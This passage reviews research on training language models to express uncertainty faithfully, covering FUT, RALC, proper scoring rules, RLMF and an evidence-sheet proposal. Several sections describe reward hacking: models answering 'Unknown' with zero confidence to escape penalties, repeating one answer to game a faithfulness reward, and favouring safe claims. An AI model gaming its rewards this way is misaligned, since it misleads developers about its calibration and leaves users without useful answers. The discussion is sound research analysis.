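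They trained three open models on 5,654 PopQA questions and tested them on 932 others. In one version of FUT, a second model worked the hedge into the sentence. In the other, a program added a stock sentence such as "It is likely" at the end. These are the cMFG scores:

| Condition | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Request to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
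| FUT, hedge at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| FUT, hedge within the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The best scores are only slightly above the 0.75 that a model could get by using the same hedge in every answer. The number of answers with a faithfulness score below 0.5 is better evidence that the hedges follow confidence. With the hedge inside the sentence, only 50 of OLMo 2 13B's 932 answers scored that low. When training lowered an answer's score, the model had usually been confident and its new wording was too weak.

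The gains carried over to two other sets of trivia questions, on which OLMo 2 13B scored 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the questions and the version of FUT. Building the data took 15 hours and training took about 2.5 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. After that, each answer takes almost no extra computation.

A model can score well and still give unhelpful answers. When someone asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director, which denies one answer without offering another. "I don't know, but my best guess is Bryan Elsley" would express similar doubt without suggesting that the model has evidence against Elsley. The problem is common. OLMo 2 13B used "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its answers on PopQA. The method also works with other phrases. A list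 running from "highly improbable" to "definite" scored slightly higher (0.80), so a developer could probably use phrases that present a weak answer as a guess.

Liu and colleagues found more serious problems when they applied FUT to other models. Llama 3.1 8B kept its accuracy of 31%, but Qwen3-8B's fell from 55% to 38%, far more than any loss in the original tests. Liu and colleagues also report that FUT's benefits were largely confined to questions like those in its training data. Their scores only partly support this, as the results look more erratic than narrow. After training on PopQA, Qwen3-8B improved by just 0.04 on PopQA itself and by 0.07 to 0.20 on most of the other sets, while its score on another trivia set fell from 0.57 to 0.48.

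Liu and colleagues' complaint about FUT's style is easier to accept. Its answers repeated the same hedges and sentence structures, especially in longer texts, which is unsurprising after training on thousands of sentences built from nine phrases. Human raters found the wording from Liu and colleagues' own method more varied in 98% of comparisons. cMFG doesn't penalise repetition, so a developer who looked only at that score would miss the problem.

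### Rewriting the answer afterwards

Developers can also correct the wording after the model has finished. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) did this in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* by replacing one phrase with another. They studied language models as well as radiologists, who write phrases like "likely pneumonia". They represented each phrase as a Beta distribution fitted to surveys of how people interpret it. "Maybe", for example, could be a curve centred on 0.5 that falls away towards 0 and 1.

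Given a set of past statements and what turned out to be true, they calculate how each possible swap would change the calibration error:

cost of replacing phrase *k* with phrase *l* = (error after the swap − error now) ÷ share of statements that use *k*.

Optimal transport, a standard optimisation method, then finds the combination of swaps that most reduces the error without greatly changing how often each phrase appears. A person can follow the resulting advice, such as changing 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe".

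The advice doesn't specify which 30% to swap, and the method chooses them at random. It can therefore correct general overconfidence, but it can't move hedges to the doubtful cases. It also treats each phrase separately, although the two hedges in "I think it is probably" affect each other.

Yeh and colleagues developed this idea into Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration (RALC), which rewrites each answer individually. It uses a lexicon of hedges that they built in advance. For each hedge, a language model wrote 20 sentences about things nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home." The team's three small judge models then rated how confident each sentence sounded, and the team fitted a Beta distribution to the up to 180 ratings for each hedge.

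Suppose a model says that a composer was born in Leeds. RALC takes four steps:

1. It estimates the model's confidence. In the version that worked best, the model answers 20 times and a program groups the answers by meaning. If 14 are in the largest group and 6 are not, the estimate is a Beta distribution with α = 14 and β = 6, whose mean is 0.7.
2. It corrects the mean, μ, for the model's usual overconfidence, with a formula called Platt scaling: corrected μ = σ(*w* × ln(μ ÷ (1 − μ)) + *b*). Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and *w* and *b* come from questions with known answers. With *w* = 0.6 and *b* = −0.5, for example, 0.7 becomes 0.5. The sum α + β stays at 20, so the corrected distribution has α = β = 10.
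3. It searches the lexicon for the 30 hedges with the closest means, then picks the 5 whose whole distributions are most similar to the target.
4. A second model receives the original answer and these five hedges, and rewrites the answer to match, perhaps as "It's about even whether the composer was born in Leeds."

Yeh and colleagues tested RALC on five open models and three sets of questions. They used 30% of each set to learn the correction and the rest for testing. The table shows the average calibration error of the wording, where lower is better:

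| Questions | Original answers | Simple request to hedge | RALC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The lexicon's suggested hedges also help. When the team gave the rewriting model only the corrected distribution, the final wording followed that distribution much less closely.

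RALC was much less successful at showing which answers were wrong. The AUROC of the wording rose from 0.51 to 0.64 on academic questions and from 0.50 to 0.59 on reading comprehension, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Much of the fall in calibration error therefore probably came from making overconfident models more cautious in general. The results also depended on how confidence was estimated. When RALC used the token probabilities of the sampled answers instead of how far the answers agreed, Faithfulness Divergence for one model on the academic questions rose from 0.58 to 1.33, which was worse than leaving the answers unchanged.

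The three small models that rated the hedges for the lexicon also judged the rewritten answers. If they all misread a phrase the same way, the error would enter the lexicon and then go unnoticed in the evaluation.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they require and what they aim for:

| Method | What the developer needs | Extra cost per answer | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaFaith | control of the system prompt | a longer prompt | the model's own confidence |
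| Steering | access to hidden states | several sampled answers, or a probe | the model's own confidence |
| FUT | ability to fine-tune the model | almost none | the model's own confidence |
| RALC | questions with known answers and a second model | 20 sampled answers and a rewrite | the truth |

Someone building on a closed model can use MetaFaith or RALC, and can also use FUT if the model's owner offers fine-tuning. For a chatbot with millions of users, a single training run costs far less than sampling 20 answers to every question. Sampling may be affordable for a few hundred medical summaries a day, and the developer can change the hedges without retraining.

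A developer can change a method's target more easily than the table suggests, by adding or removing a correction step. Without its correction step, RALC would match hedges to the model's own confidence rather than aim at the truth. To make FUT aim at the truth, a developer who has questions with known answers could add a correction before looking up the hedge.

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) measured what such a correction adds by comparing two versions of GPT-4.1-mini. One was fine-tuned to report how consistent its answers were, and the other to report how often answers of that consistency were correct. The correction reduced calibration error by 0.27, a large improvement, but barely changed how well the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (a change of −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval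 from −0.03 to 0.01). This makes sense because a correction like Platt scaling normally adjusts the estimates without changing their order, so it can't single out wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

The two targets can also conflict. *MetaFaith* tested three published methods for factual calibration on four models, and two of them sharply reduced faithfulness. GPT-4o Mini's cMFG on PopQA fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one and 0.21 with the other. A model that never hedges gets 0.5, so scores this low are hard to interpret. They are better evidence that a conflict exists than of its size. The third method, temperature scaling, adjusts the model's probabilities with a single learned number. It changed scores by −0.04 to +0.09, so factual calibration doesn't always harm faithfulness.

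A developer who has known answers to the kinds of questions users ask should usually train the model's hedges to match its accuracy rather than its confidence (how often it would repeat a claim), because readers act on whether a claim is right. This could work for a tool that answers questions about one company's products. It usually won't work for a general chatbot, because the correction needed to get from confidence to accuracy varies by subject. In Yeh and colleagues' tests, the models' consistency exceeded their accuracy by 0.18 on academic questions and by 0.33 on common misconceptions. A correction learned on the misconceptions could make the model too cautious about academic subjects, and one learned on academic subjects would leave it overconfident about misconceptions. When a developer can't tell which correction applies, it is safer to match hedges to the model's confidence.

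## Training hedges to follow confidence: reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed examples of fine-tuning with a scoring rule. It is difficult to find a rule that scores accurate hedging higher than sounding sure, and some of the most common rules fail to do this.

### Rewards that make models overconfident

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues examined human preference datasets used in post-training and found that raters were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Jixuan Leng and colleagues found a similar bias in reward models, which stand in for human raters during training. These models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality.

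Developers can avoid the influence of raters' preferences by rewarding only correct answers, as they often do when they train models to reason. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small open models that had to answer a question and state their confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The simplest rule gave 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Models trained under it were generally the most overconfident in the study. Because the rule ignores stated confidence, it doesn't reward high numbers, but it also doesn't correct a model that starts out overconfident.

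### Proper scoring rules

To make the stated confidence count, developers can borrow scoring rules from weather forecasting and statistics. Suppose a claim is true 60% of the time, and its wording leads a reader to give it a probability *q*. The *log score* is ln *q* if the claim turns out true and ln(1 − *q*) if it turns out false, so the average is

0.6 × ln *q* + 0.4 × ln(1 − *q*).

Higher is better. The last column gives the average Brier score for comparison, where lower is better.

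| Reader's probability | Log score if true | Log score if false | Average log score | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.05 | −3.00 | −1.23 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | −1.20 | −0.36 | −0.87 | 0.33 |

Both scores are best when the reader's probability is 0.6, the true rate. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if the true rate always gives a better average score than any other probability.

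The log score penalizes confident errors much more severely than the Brier score does. If a reader gives a true claim a probability of zero, the log score is minus infinity, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Neither rule penalizes small mismatches much. When the evidence supports 0.6, leading the reader to 0.5 lowers the expected log score by only 0.02, so the training signal is weak once the wording is roughly right.

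### When giving up pays

Rewarding a model for accurate confidence creates a loophole, because the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. If it has a 60% chance of being right and states 0.6, its average Brier penalty is 0.24. If it replies "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, the answer counts as wrong, but the confidence is perfectly accurate, so the penalty is zero. Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*. When they trained Qwen 2.5 3B with only the Brier score or only the log score, it got almost every question wrong on all four question sets.

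Mehul Damani and colleagues had proposed a remedy in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), which is to add a point for a correct answer. If the model has a chance *p* of being right and states it honestly, its average reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

This average is never negative, so an honest attempt always earns at least as much as giving up. But if the developer doubles the Brier penalty, the average becomes *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. The model then does better by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on reading questions from which Tan and colleagues had removed some of the source passages.

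| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 42% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness and log score | 20% | 6% | 2% |

Under the double penalty, the model lost more than half its correct answers on hard questions but only about a sixth on easy ones, as the formula predicts. The loophole doesn't always appear in practice. On one set of maths problems the double penalty barely changed accuracy, while on another it cut accuracy to almost zero.

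Proper rules also differ in which mistakes they punish more. Adam Kalai and colleagues (2026) suggest grading models as in a quiz with a known threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. With a threshold of 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points, so answering pays only if the chance of being right exceeds 75%. Tan and colleagues turn this into a reward for a stated confidence *c* by treating the model as having answered at every threshold below *c* and abstained at every threshold above it. If all thresholds count equally, the totals are:

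- for a right answer, *c*
- for a wrong answer, *c* + ln(1 − *c*).

This rule punishes overclaiming more than underclaiming. For a model with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.8 lowers the average reward by 0.077 and stating 0.4 lowers it by 0.038. The Brier score would punish the two errors equally. In most of the tests, rules that were harsher on overclaiming produced less overconfident models, which could suit a medical chatbot. But a theoretically sound rule can still disrupt training. On the second set of maths problems, accuracy on easy questions was 33% with the equal-threshold rule and 53% with the reward for correctness alone.

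### Scoring the reader's forecasts

A single confidence score suits a short answer, but a paragraph about a disease may contain ten claims, and people may use it to answer questions that nobody asked the model. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) address this in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* by scoring the predictions a reader would make from the text.

They call a model *linguistically calibrated* if its text enables readers to make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Suppose doctors read a model's notes on many patients and, in one group of cases, give the most likely diagnosis a probability of 60%. If the notes are calibrated, 60% of those diagnoses are right. Whether the notes are calibrated depends on the reader, because one doctor may take "likely" to mean 70% and another may take it to mean 90%.

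The reason for this definition comes from decision theory. Readers with fully calibrated forecasts can correctly work out the average loss from each course of action, and so choose the best one given the forecasts. If only the probability of the most likely answer is calibrated, this guarantee holds for fewer decisions, but they include the common one of whether to act on that answer or hold off.

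Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, in five steps:

1. Take a trivia question with a known answer, and turn it into an open request such as "Write a paragraph about the type of creature that a tanager is."
2. Have the model write eight paragraphs. Claude 2 then merges them into one, with a stated confidence for each claim based on how many of the eight paragraphs contain it.
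3. Fine-tune the model on 10,000 requests and merged paragraphs.
4. Have the fine-tuned model write new paragraphs. A simulated reader tries to answer the original trivia question from each paragraph alone, and gives a probability to each answer it finds there.
5. Reward the model with the log of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

The second and third steps, called *summary distillation*, resemble Faithful Uncertainty Tuning because both methods build hedged examples from the model's own repeated answers. The last two steps are *decision-based reinforcement learning*. A paragraph that suggests no answer scores poorly here because the correct answer gets a probability of zero. To keep the log finite, the team treats any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, so the worst log score is about −9.2.

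The simulated reader consists of two small models that learned to imitate Claude 2's readings. One lists the answers that a paragraph offers and the other rates each answer separately. The ratings might therefore add up to more than 1, and a paragraph that made every answer look certain would earn a perfect log score. To prevent this, the team subtracts a penalty:

reward = ln(probability of the correct answer) − 5 × |1 − sum of the probabilities|.

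The rule provably stays strictly proper with any penalty weight above 1. A further penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its fine-tuned version.

The table shows the calibration error of the forecasts, where lower is better. The first column of results is for the same Llama model after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. A language model did the reading in every row except the second.

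| Test | Correctness reward | Summary distillation | Decision-based reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Jeopardy questions | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Biographies, claim by claim | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The model also answered slightly more questions correctly than the one rewarded for correctness, for example 64.7% against 63.3% on TriviaQA. Its confidence varied widely and tracked accuracy fairly closely, so it wasn't lowering its error by giving every answer the same hedge.

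These results support the method, but less strongly than comparing the first and last columns suggests. The correctness-trained model expressed no doubt, so its calibration error roughly equals its error rate, and almost any sensible hedging would have reduced that calibration error. Summary distillation alone achieved 56% to 90% of the total reduction, depending on the test. A developer who can't afford reinforcement learning could therefore get much of the benefit from fine-tuning.

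The improvement partly carried over to new subjects. The model trained only on trivia, but its calibration error also fell on biomedical questions and even on biographies, a task it had never practised. The error on biomedical questions was still 0.34, which means that the confidence readers took from the text was typically about 34 percentage points away from the actual accuracy. That is enough to badly mislead someone using these paragraphs to make a medical decision. In the biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 40% to 47%. Band and colleagues attribute at least part of this gain to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

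### How far to trust the simulated reader

The method can only be as good as its simulated reader. Human readers' forecasts had a calibration error of 0.12, almost the same as Claude 2's, but their confidence on individual forecasts matched Claude's less closely. When they read the final model's paragraphs, people's confidence correlated at 0.63 with Claude's, compared with 0.89 between one person and another on a small sample.

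The human readers were also unusually well matched to the simulated reader. Band and colleagues began with 117 crowdworkers, picked the 15 who did best on a test with unambiguous examples, then dropped five whose answers agreed too little with Claude's. They told the remaining ten to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew. Ordinary readers do neither, so the result shows that careful, literal readers can use these paragraphs, which is a weaker claim than the definition seems to imply.

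The trained model often wrote percentages, such as a 70% likelihood that one gene causes a disease and a 30% chance that another does. The reward probably encourages this, because a simulated reader can copy a percentage but has to interpret "fairly sure". Band and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave open how well models and people agree on what ambiguous phrases mean, which is the harder part of the problem for a chatbot that should write ordinary prose.

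### From readers to numbers

In *LACIE* (2024), Elias Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also used a simulated listener, training a model to write answers that the listener accepts when they are right and rejects when they are wrong. Because the listener can only accept or reject, the reward encourages the model to separate right answers from wrong ones more than to convey an exact probability.

Other researchers removed the reader and rewarded the model's numerical confidence directly, as Damani and colleagues did for short answers. Caiqi Zhang and colleagues extended this to longer text in *Reinforcement Learning for Better Verbalized Confidence in Long-Form Generation* (2025), using a method called LoVeC. The model writes a confidence score after every sentence, and a logarithmic scoring rule rewards it for how well that score matches a judgement of whether the sentence is factually correct.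 Every claim therefore gets feedback, whereas Band's method gives feedback only on the part of a paragraph that answers one trivia question.

A reward of this kind needs a reliable fact-checker, and it leaves a milder version of the loophole that Tan and colleagues describe. The log score is best for sentences that are almost certainly true or false, so a model can score well by making safe claims. For example, "She was a writer" with a confidence of 0.99 will usually score better than an honest guess at where she was born.

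### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to faithful calibration, in which the confidence a model expresses should match how consistent its own answers are. Their method, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), also starts with numbers. The model first learns to write a confidence score from 0 to 1 after each sentence, by fine-tuning on 1,800 of its own answers labelled with measured confidence. It then trains on 2,000 PopQA questions, writing 32 answers to each. The training program scores these answers and compares them with one another to estimate the model's intrinsic confidence.

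The reward for an answer is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What earns a high reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | each sentence's score is close to the model's measured confidence in it | 12 |
| Factual calibration | the average score is high for a right answer and low for a wrong one | 1 |
| Correctness | the answer is right | 1 |
| Strict format | every sentence and score has the proper markers | 3 |
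| Partial format | the answer has few formatting errors | 3 |

The faithfulness term is the average over sentences of

1 − (stated score − measured confidence)².

If a model states a confidence of 0.9 for a sentence in which its measured confidence is 0.6, it loses 12 × 0.3² = 1.08 points, slightly more than the 1 point it gets for a correct answer. Correctness still affects the reward, but much less than the match between stated and measured confidence does.

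Standard reinforcement learning of this type strengthens answers that beat the average for their question and weakens the rest. RLMF adds extra weight for accurate self-judgment. After each answer, the training program asks the model how well its stated scores match its internal confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then calculates the share of sentences whose scores really were within 0.1 of the measured confidence. The accuracy of the self-judgment is

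*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

If an answer's faithfulness is above average, the program multiplies its lead over the average by 1 + *Z*. Otherwise it changes nothing. Suppose two answers are both 0.5 points above average on faithfulness and all their scores are within the margin. If the model predicted 0.9 for the first, *Z* is 0.99 and the lead grows to about 1.0. If it predicted 0.2 for the second, *Z* is 0.36 and the lead grows to only 0.68. The idea is that a model that can predict when its scores are accurate will more easily learn to make them accurate.

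Liu and colleagues also use the model's own ratings to choose its training questions. Before training, the model rates how well the wording of its answer to each question matches its confidence, and they keep the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest. In a separate stage, a second model turns the numerical scores into hedges.

These are the average cMFG scores on ten question sets:

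| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| MetaFaith | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning without the self-judgment weight | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| RLMF, numerical scores | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| RLMF, rewritten as hedges | 0.84 | 0.83 |

GPT-5 scored 0.51 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.54, even when prompted to hedge precisely. Unlike the results of prompting and fine-tuning, the RLMF averages are clearly above the 0.75 that a model could get by hedging every answer the same way. On PopQA, the trained models were also about equally faithful at low and high confidence, which a constant hedge couldn't achieve. This is the best evidence so far that training can make a model's expressed confidence follow its consistency.

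Correctness didn't suffer. Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen.

### What the extra parts of RLMF contribute

Liu and colleagues report that RLMF improves on standard reinforcement learning by up to 63%. That figure comes from Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.83 on the adjusted measure, cMFG*, with the self-judgment weight and 0.51 without it. For the other three models they trained, the gain was 0.07. They also found that standard reinforcement learning often made models write gibberish after a missing marker, and that this happened less often with RLMF. Part of the 63% gain may therefore come from steadier training rather than better self-knowledge.

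The self-judgment weight and the choice of questions work better together than alone:

| Average cMFG* | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected questions, no self-judgment weight | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Random questions, self-judgment weight | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The method seems sensitive to its training settings. When the team applied the weight to all answers instead of only the more faithful ones, Llama's score fell to 0.69 and its accuracy to 19%. In earlier experiments with a simpler set-up, removing the reward for correctness cut accuracy on PopQA from 39% to 27%, and roughly doubling the weight on faithfulness lowered the faithfulness score. Developers who use other models or tasks will probably need to tune these settings again.

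The claim that the method generalises from a single question set needs qualifying too. The reinforcement learning used only PopQA, and replacing it with any of three other sets worked nearly as well (0.80 or 0.81). But the earlier fine-tuning used examples from all ten test sets, with measured confidence included. Without that stage, Qwen's average was about 0.69 instead of 0.83. Liu and colleagues also used scores on PopQA's test questions to choose the best version of each model, and scores across the test sets to choose the system prompt. The headline figures are therefore probably a little high, though not by enough to erase the large lead.

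A model can also earn the faithfulness reward by changing its confidence instead of the scores it states. If it learned to repeat one answer every time, a stated confidence of 1 would be perfectly faithful even when the answer was wrong. The correctness and factual calibration terms discourage this, but their combined weight is a sixth of the weight on faithfulness. A developer could check for this problem by comparing how often the model repeats its answers before and after training.

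### What gets lost between number and words

The rewriting stage of RLMF uses a table that links scores to hedges. Liu and colleagues sorted many hedges into bands 0.05 wide, using average human ratings from two surveys. For each sentence, the rewriting model receives 20 hedges from the band that matches its score, along with instructions about style and audience, so a developer can change a chatbot's tone without retraining it.

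Converting numerical scores to phrases loses almost nothing by the judge model's ratings. Llama's average cMFG* fell from 0.84 to 0.82, and Qwen's stayed at 0.83. Human readers probably lose more precision, because the bands use average ratings and individual readers disagree about a word like "likely" by much more than the width of a band.

Information is also lost before the rewriting begins, because each sentence gets only one score. If a model has high confidence in who won a prize but less in the year, a sentence score of 0.6 doesn't show which part is in doubt. The rewriting model may then hedge the name as well. Scoring each claim separately would solve this, but it would take more computation and make the output more cluttered.

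Words also have an advantage over numbers. The rewritten answers avoid the unhelpful denials that Faithful Uncertainty Tuning often produced. When asked who produced the film *Compliance*, the model named a company as its best guess and added that it "could easily be wrong".

### Collapse into stock phrases

Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of phrases a model uses. Once a phrase has led to a high reward, the model uses it more often, and unless the reward also favors variety, nothing restores the alternatives. Band and colleagues' sample answers about a novel, metalloids, plant dormancy and a disease gene, for example, all open with "Based on my understanding", and two of them end with a sentence that begins "Overall, despite my lack of complete knowledge".

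The reward may also encourage the model to add filler answers. It requires the probabilities of all the answers to add up to 1, so a model that is 75% sure of one answer has to assign the other 25% to others. The trained model gave *Treasure Island* a 75% chance of being the book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel, and *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* a 15% chance. Few readers would find the second answer useful, and some might take it seriously.

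Liu and colleagues give this narrowing as one reason for training on numbers and having a second model choose the words. Three graduate students compared the rewritten answers with those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning on 120 examples. Counting ties as half, they found the rewritten answers more natural in 98% of cases, more helpful in 95% and better suited to the context in 96%. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the students saw three answers from each system side by side, which made the repetition in Faithful Uncertainty Tuning's answers easy to spot. It also tests the rewriting more than the reinforcement learning, since a developer could give the same rewriting model scores from any other source, such as resampling, and would probably get equally varied prose.

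## Training a model to choose between "associated with", "suggests" and "causes"

Training a model to hedge according to its confidence doesn't teach it which verb a study justifies. Suppose a model summarises the one-off coffee survey ten times, writing six times that coffee drinkers "reported less depression" and four times that coffee "reduces depression". A judge model looking for contradictions would find none, because both sentences could be true. The model's measured confidence in each would therefore be 1, and a method such as Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would label both as certain, although the survey supports only the first.

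The model can state with certainty what the survey reports, but only the survey's design determines how strongly its results support a claim about coffee's effects.

Rewarding true claims wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose a small survey finds more lung cancer among smokers. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is true, so the model would be rewarded for writing it, even though the survey alone couldn't establish it. A model trained this way would learn to repeat what it already knows instead of reading the document. A good summary would report the survey's finding as an association and attribute the causal conclusion to the wider research.

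A developer could instead ask the model how well the study supports each claim, and train it to choose wording that matches its answer. This works only if the model judges evidence well. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 100 medical reviews and asked 284 questions about how treatments compared. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers' conclusions 62% of the time. It matched 92% when every study agreed with their conclusion, but only 41% when none did. The models did worst when the reviewers had judged the effect uncertain. They also trusted weak studies too readily, even when a prompt told them to consider each study's design. Current models probably do better, but a developer would need to check.

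Models may also have relevant information that their answers don't express. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) trained a probe on the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one check, the probe accepted every causal link that the evidence supported, even with the causal verbs removed, and rejected every unsupported link, even with "a causes b" added to the text. The model's yes-or-no answers were less reliable. The test items had a known causal structure, so they were much simpler than a real methods section, but the result suggests that training could improve how models use information they already have.

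### What researchers have trained so far

No published experiment appears to have trained a model to choose between "associated with", "suggests" and "causes" based on a study's design. The closest work rewards models for making claims that their sources support.

*Thomson* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for a model that writes research reports. A judge splits each report into claims and checks them against the sources cited in the same paragraph. A claim without direct support can still pass if it follows from claims that have passed. This should discourage invented findings, but it is a poor test of claim strength. If a survey's abstract wrongly says that coffee reduces depression, a summary that repeats the error is still supported by the source. The check also would not penalise a claim for being too weak, because "coffee may reduce depression" follows from "coffee reduces depression".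 A separate reward for clarity penalises imprecise language, and a judge could easily treat "may" as imprecise.

*O-Researcher* (2026) trains another report-writing model, using a judge that scores comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well the report follows instructions. None of these criteria requires the wording to fit the evidence, and a bold conclusion might even look more insightful than a cautious one.

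Tests of how models rewrite text offer better material for a reward. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase scientific and radiology findings or rewrite them for newspaper readers and patients. Depending on the model and task, 13% to 75% of the new versions differed in certainty from the original. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The changes can also build up with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

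Better prompts reduced these changes but didn't eliminate them. Making the model always pick the most probable next word increased them. Peters and Chin-Yee, however, found that a temperature of 0, which has nearly the same effect, made broad conclusions less common. They measured scope while the other study measured certainty, so a setting that improves one may worsen the other.

*Possible or Definite?* (2026) measures what happens to uncertain diagnoses when a model rewrites clinical notes. It counts separately how often the model keeps, reduces, removes or adds to the uncertainty, and how often it keeps the diagnosis at all. A reward would need all of these counts, because a model penalised only for removing hedges could add needless ones or leave out doubtful diagnoses.

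Both tests treat the original wording as correct, so a reward based on them would suit careful radiology reports better than spun abstracts.

### Fine-tuning on scientific text

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn careful wording from further training on scientific material. It compared seven models fine-tuned on such material with the general models they came from. Each model wrote a 200-word paragraph from memory on each of 2,500 concepts, from engineering to the humanities, and then listed references.

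The team used Pei and Jurgens's estimator to score the certainty of the wording from 1 to 6, and token probabilities to measure the models' internal confidence. They concluded that the scientific models were "internally less confident yet linguistically more assertive". The table shows the averages before and after scientific fine-tuning, with the token figures converted from logarithms to typical probabilities.

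| Scientific model | Certainty of wording | Typical token probability |
|---|---|---|
| SciTulu 7B | 4.765 → 4.821 | 85% → 80% |
| SciTulu 70B | 4.793 → 4.802 | 81% → 84% |
| OpenScholar 8B | 4.787 → 4.793 | 70% → 69% |
| SciLitLLM 7B | 4.782 → 4.747 | 89% → 84% |
| SciLitLLM 14B | 4.807 → 4.791 | 89% → 90% |
| S1-Base 8B | 4.850 → 4.912 | 91% → 87% |
| S1-Base 32B | 4.833 → 4.853 | 86% → 90% |

Only three of the seven models (SciTulu 7B, OpenScholar and S1-Base 8B) became both more assertive and less confident. The changes in wording are tiny for a six-point scale, which the estimator may partly explain. When Belem and colleagues tested similar estimators on texts whose certainty they had altered, the scores clustered near the top and often didn't reflect the change.

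The study is therefore weak evidence that scientific fine-tuning increases overclaiming. Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that certainty is only one aspect of overclaiming and that they did not control for differences in how developers tuned the models. Their evidence on references is stronger, since the score for valid citations fell in all seven pairs. Because the models wrote from memory, the study doesn't show whether fine-tuning affects how well a summary fits its source.

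Medical fine-tuning hasn't helped models judge evidence. In tests by Polzak and colleagues, fine-tuning did not improve accuracy in any comparison and usually lowered it. Yun and colleagues found that open biomedical models detected spin 63% of the time, compared with 64% for open general models.

One likely reason is that published wording depends partly on the authors and the journal, as Wang and Yu found, not only on the study's design. To learn which verb a design justifies, a model needs examples in which the design determines the verb.

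### A proposal: evidence sheets

The procedure below would supply such examples. It is a proposal built from existing parts, and nobody appears to have tested the whole.

1. Write a finding without a causal verb. For coffee, it could be that adults who drank coffee daily scored 2 points lower on a 27-point depression scale than adults who didn't.
2. Write an *evidence sheet* for each of several study designs that could have produced the finding. The sheet records who took part, who decided how much coffee they drank, when the researchers measured depression, what they adjusted for, how many people dropped out and how precise the result was.
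3. Set the *licensed wording* for each sheet, meaning the strongest claim that the evidence supports.
4. Turn each sheet into a realistic abstract and have the model summarise it.
5. Train the model on the contrasts between sheets, then score new summaries with a claim grader.

The table applies this to coffee. The difference of 2 points is the same in every row.

| Design | Licensed wording | Typical error |
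|---|---|---|
| Survey: 4,000 adults answer one questionnaire | In a survey of 4,000 adults, daily coffee drinking was associated with slightly lower depression scores. | Daily coffee lowers depression scores. |
| Adjusted cohort: researchers follow 10,000 adults for five years to estimate coffee's effect, and adjust for income, sleep and illness | A five-year study suggests that daily coffee lowers depression scores slightly, provided no unmeasured factor explains the difference. | A five-year study shows that daily coffee lowers depression scores. |
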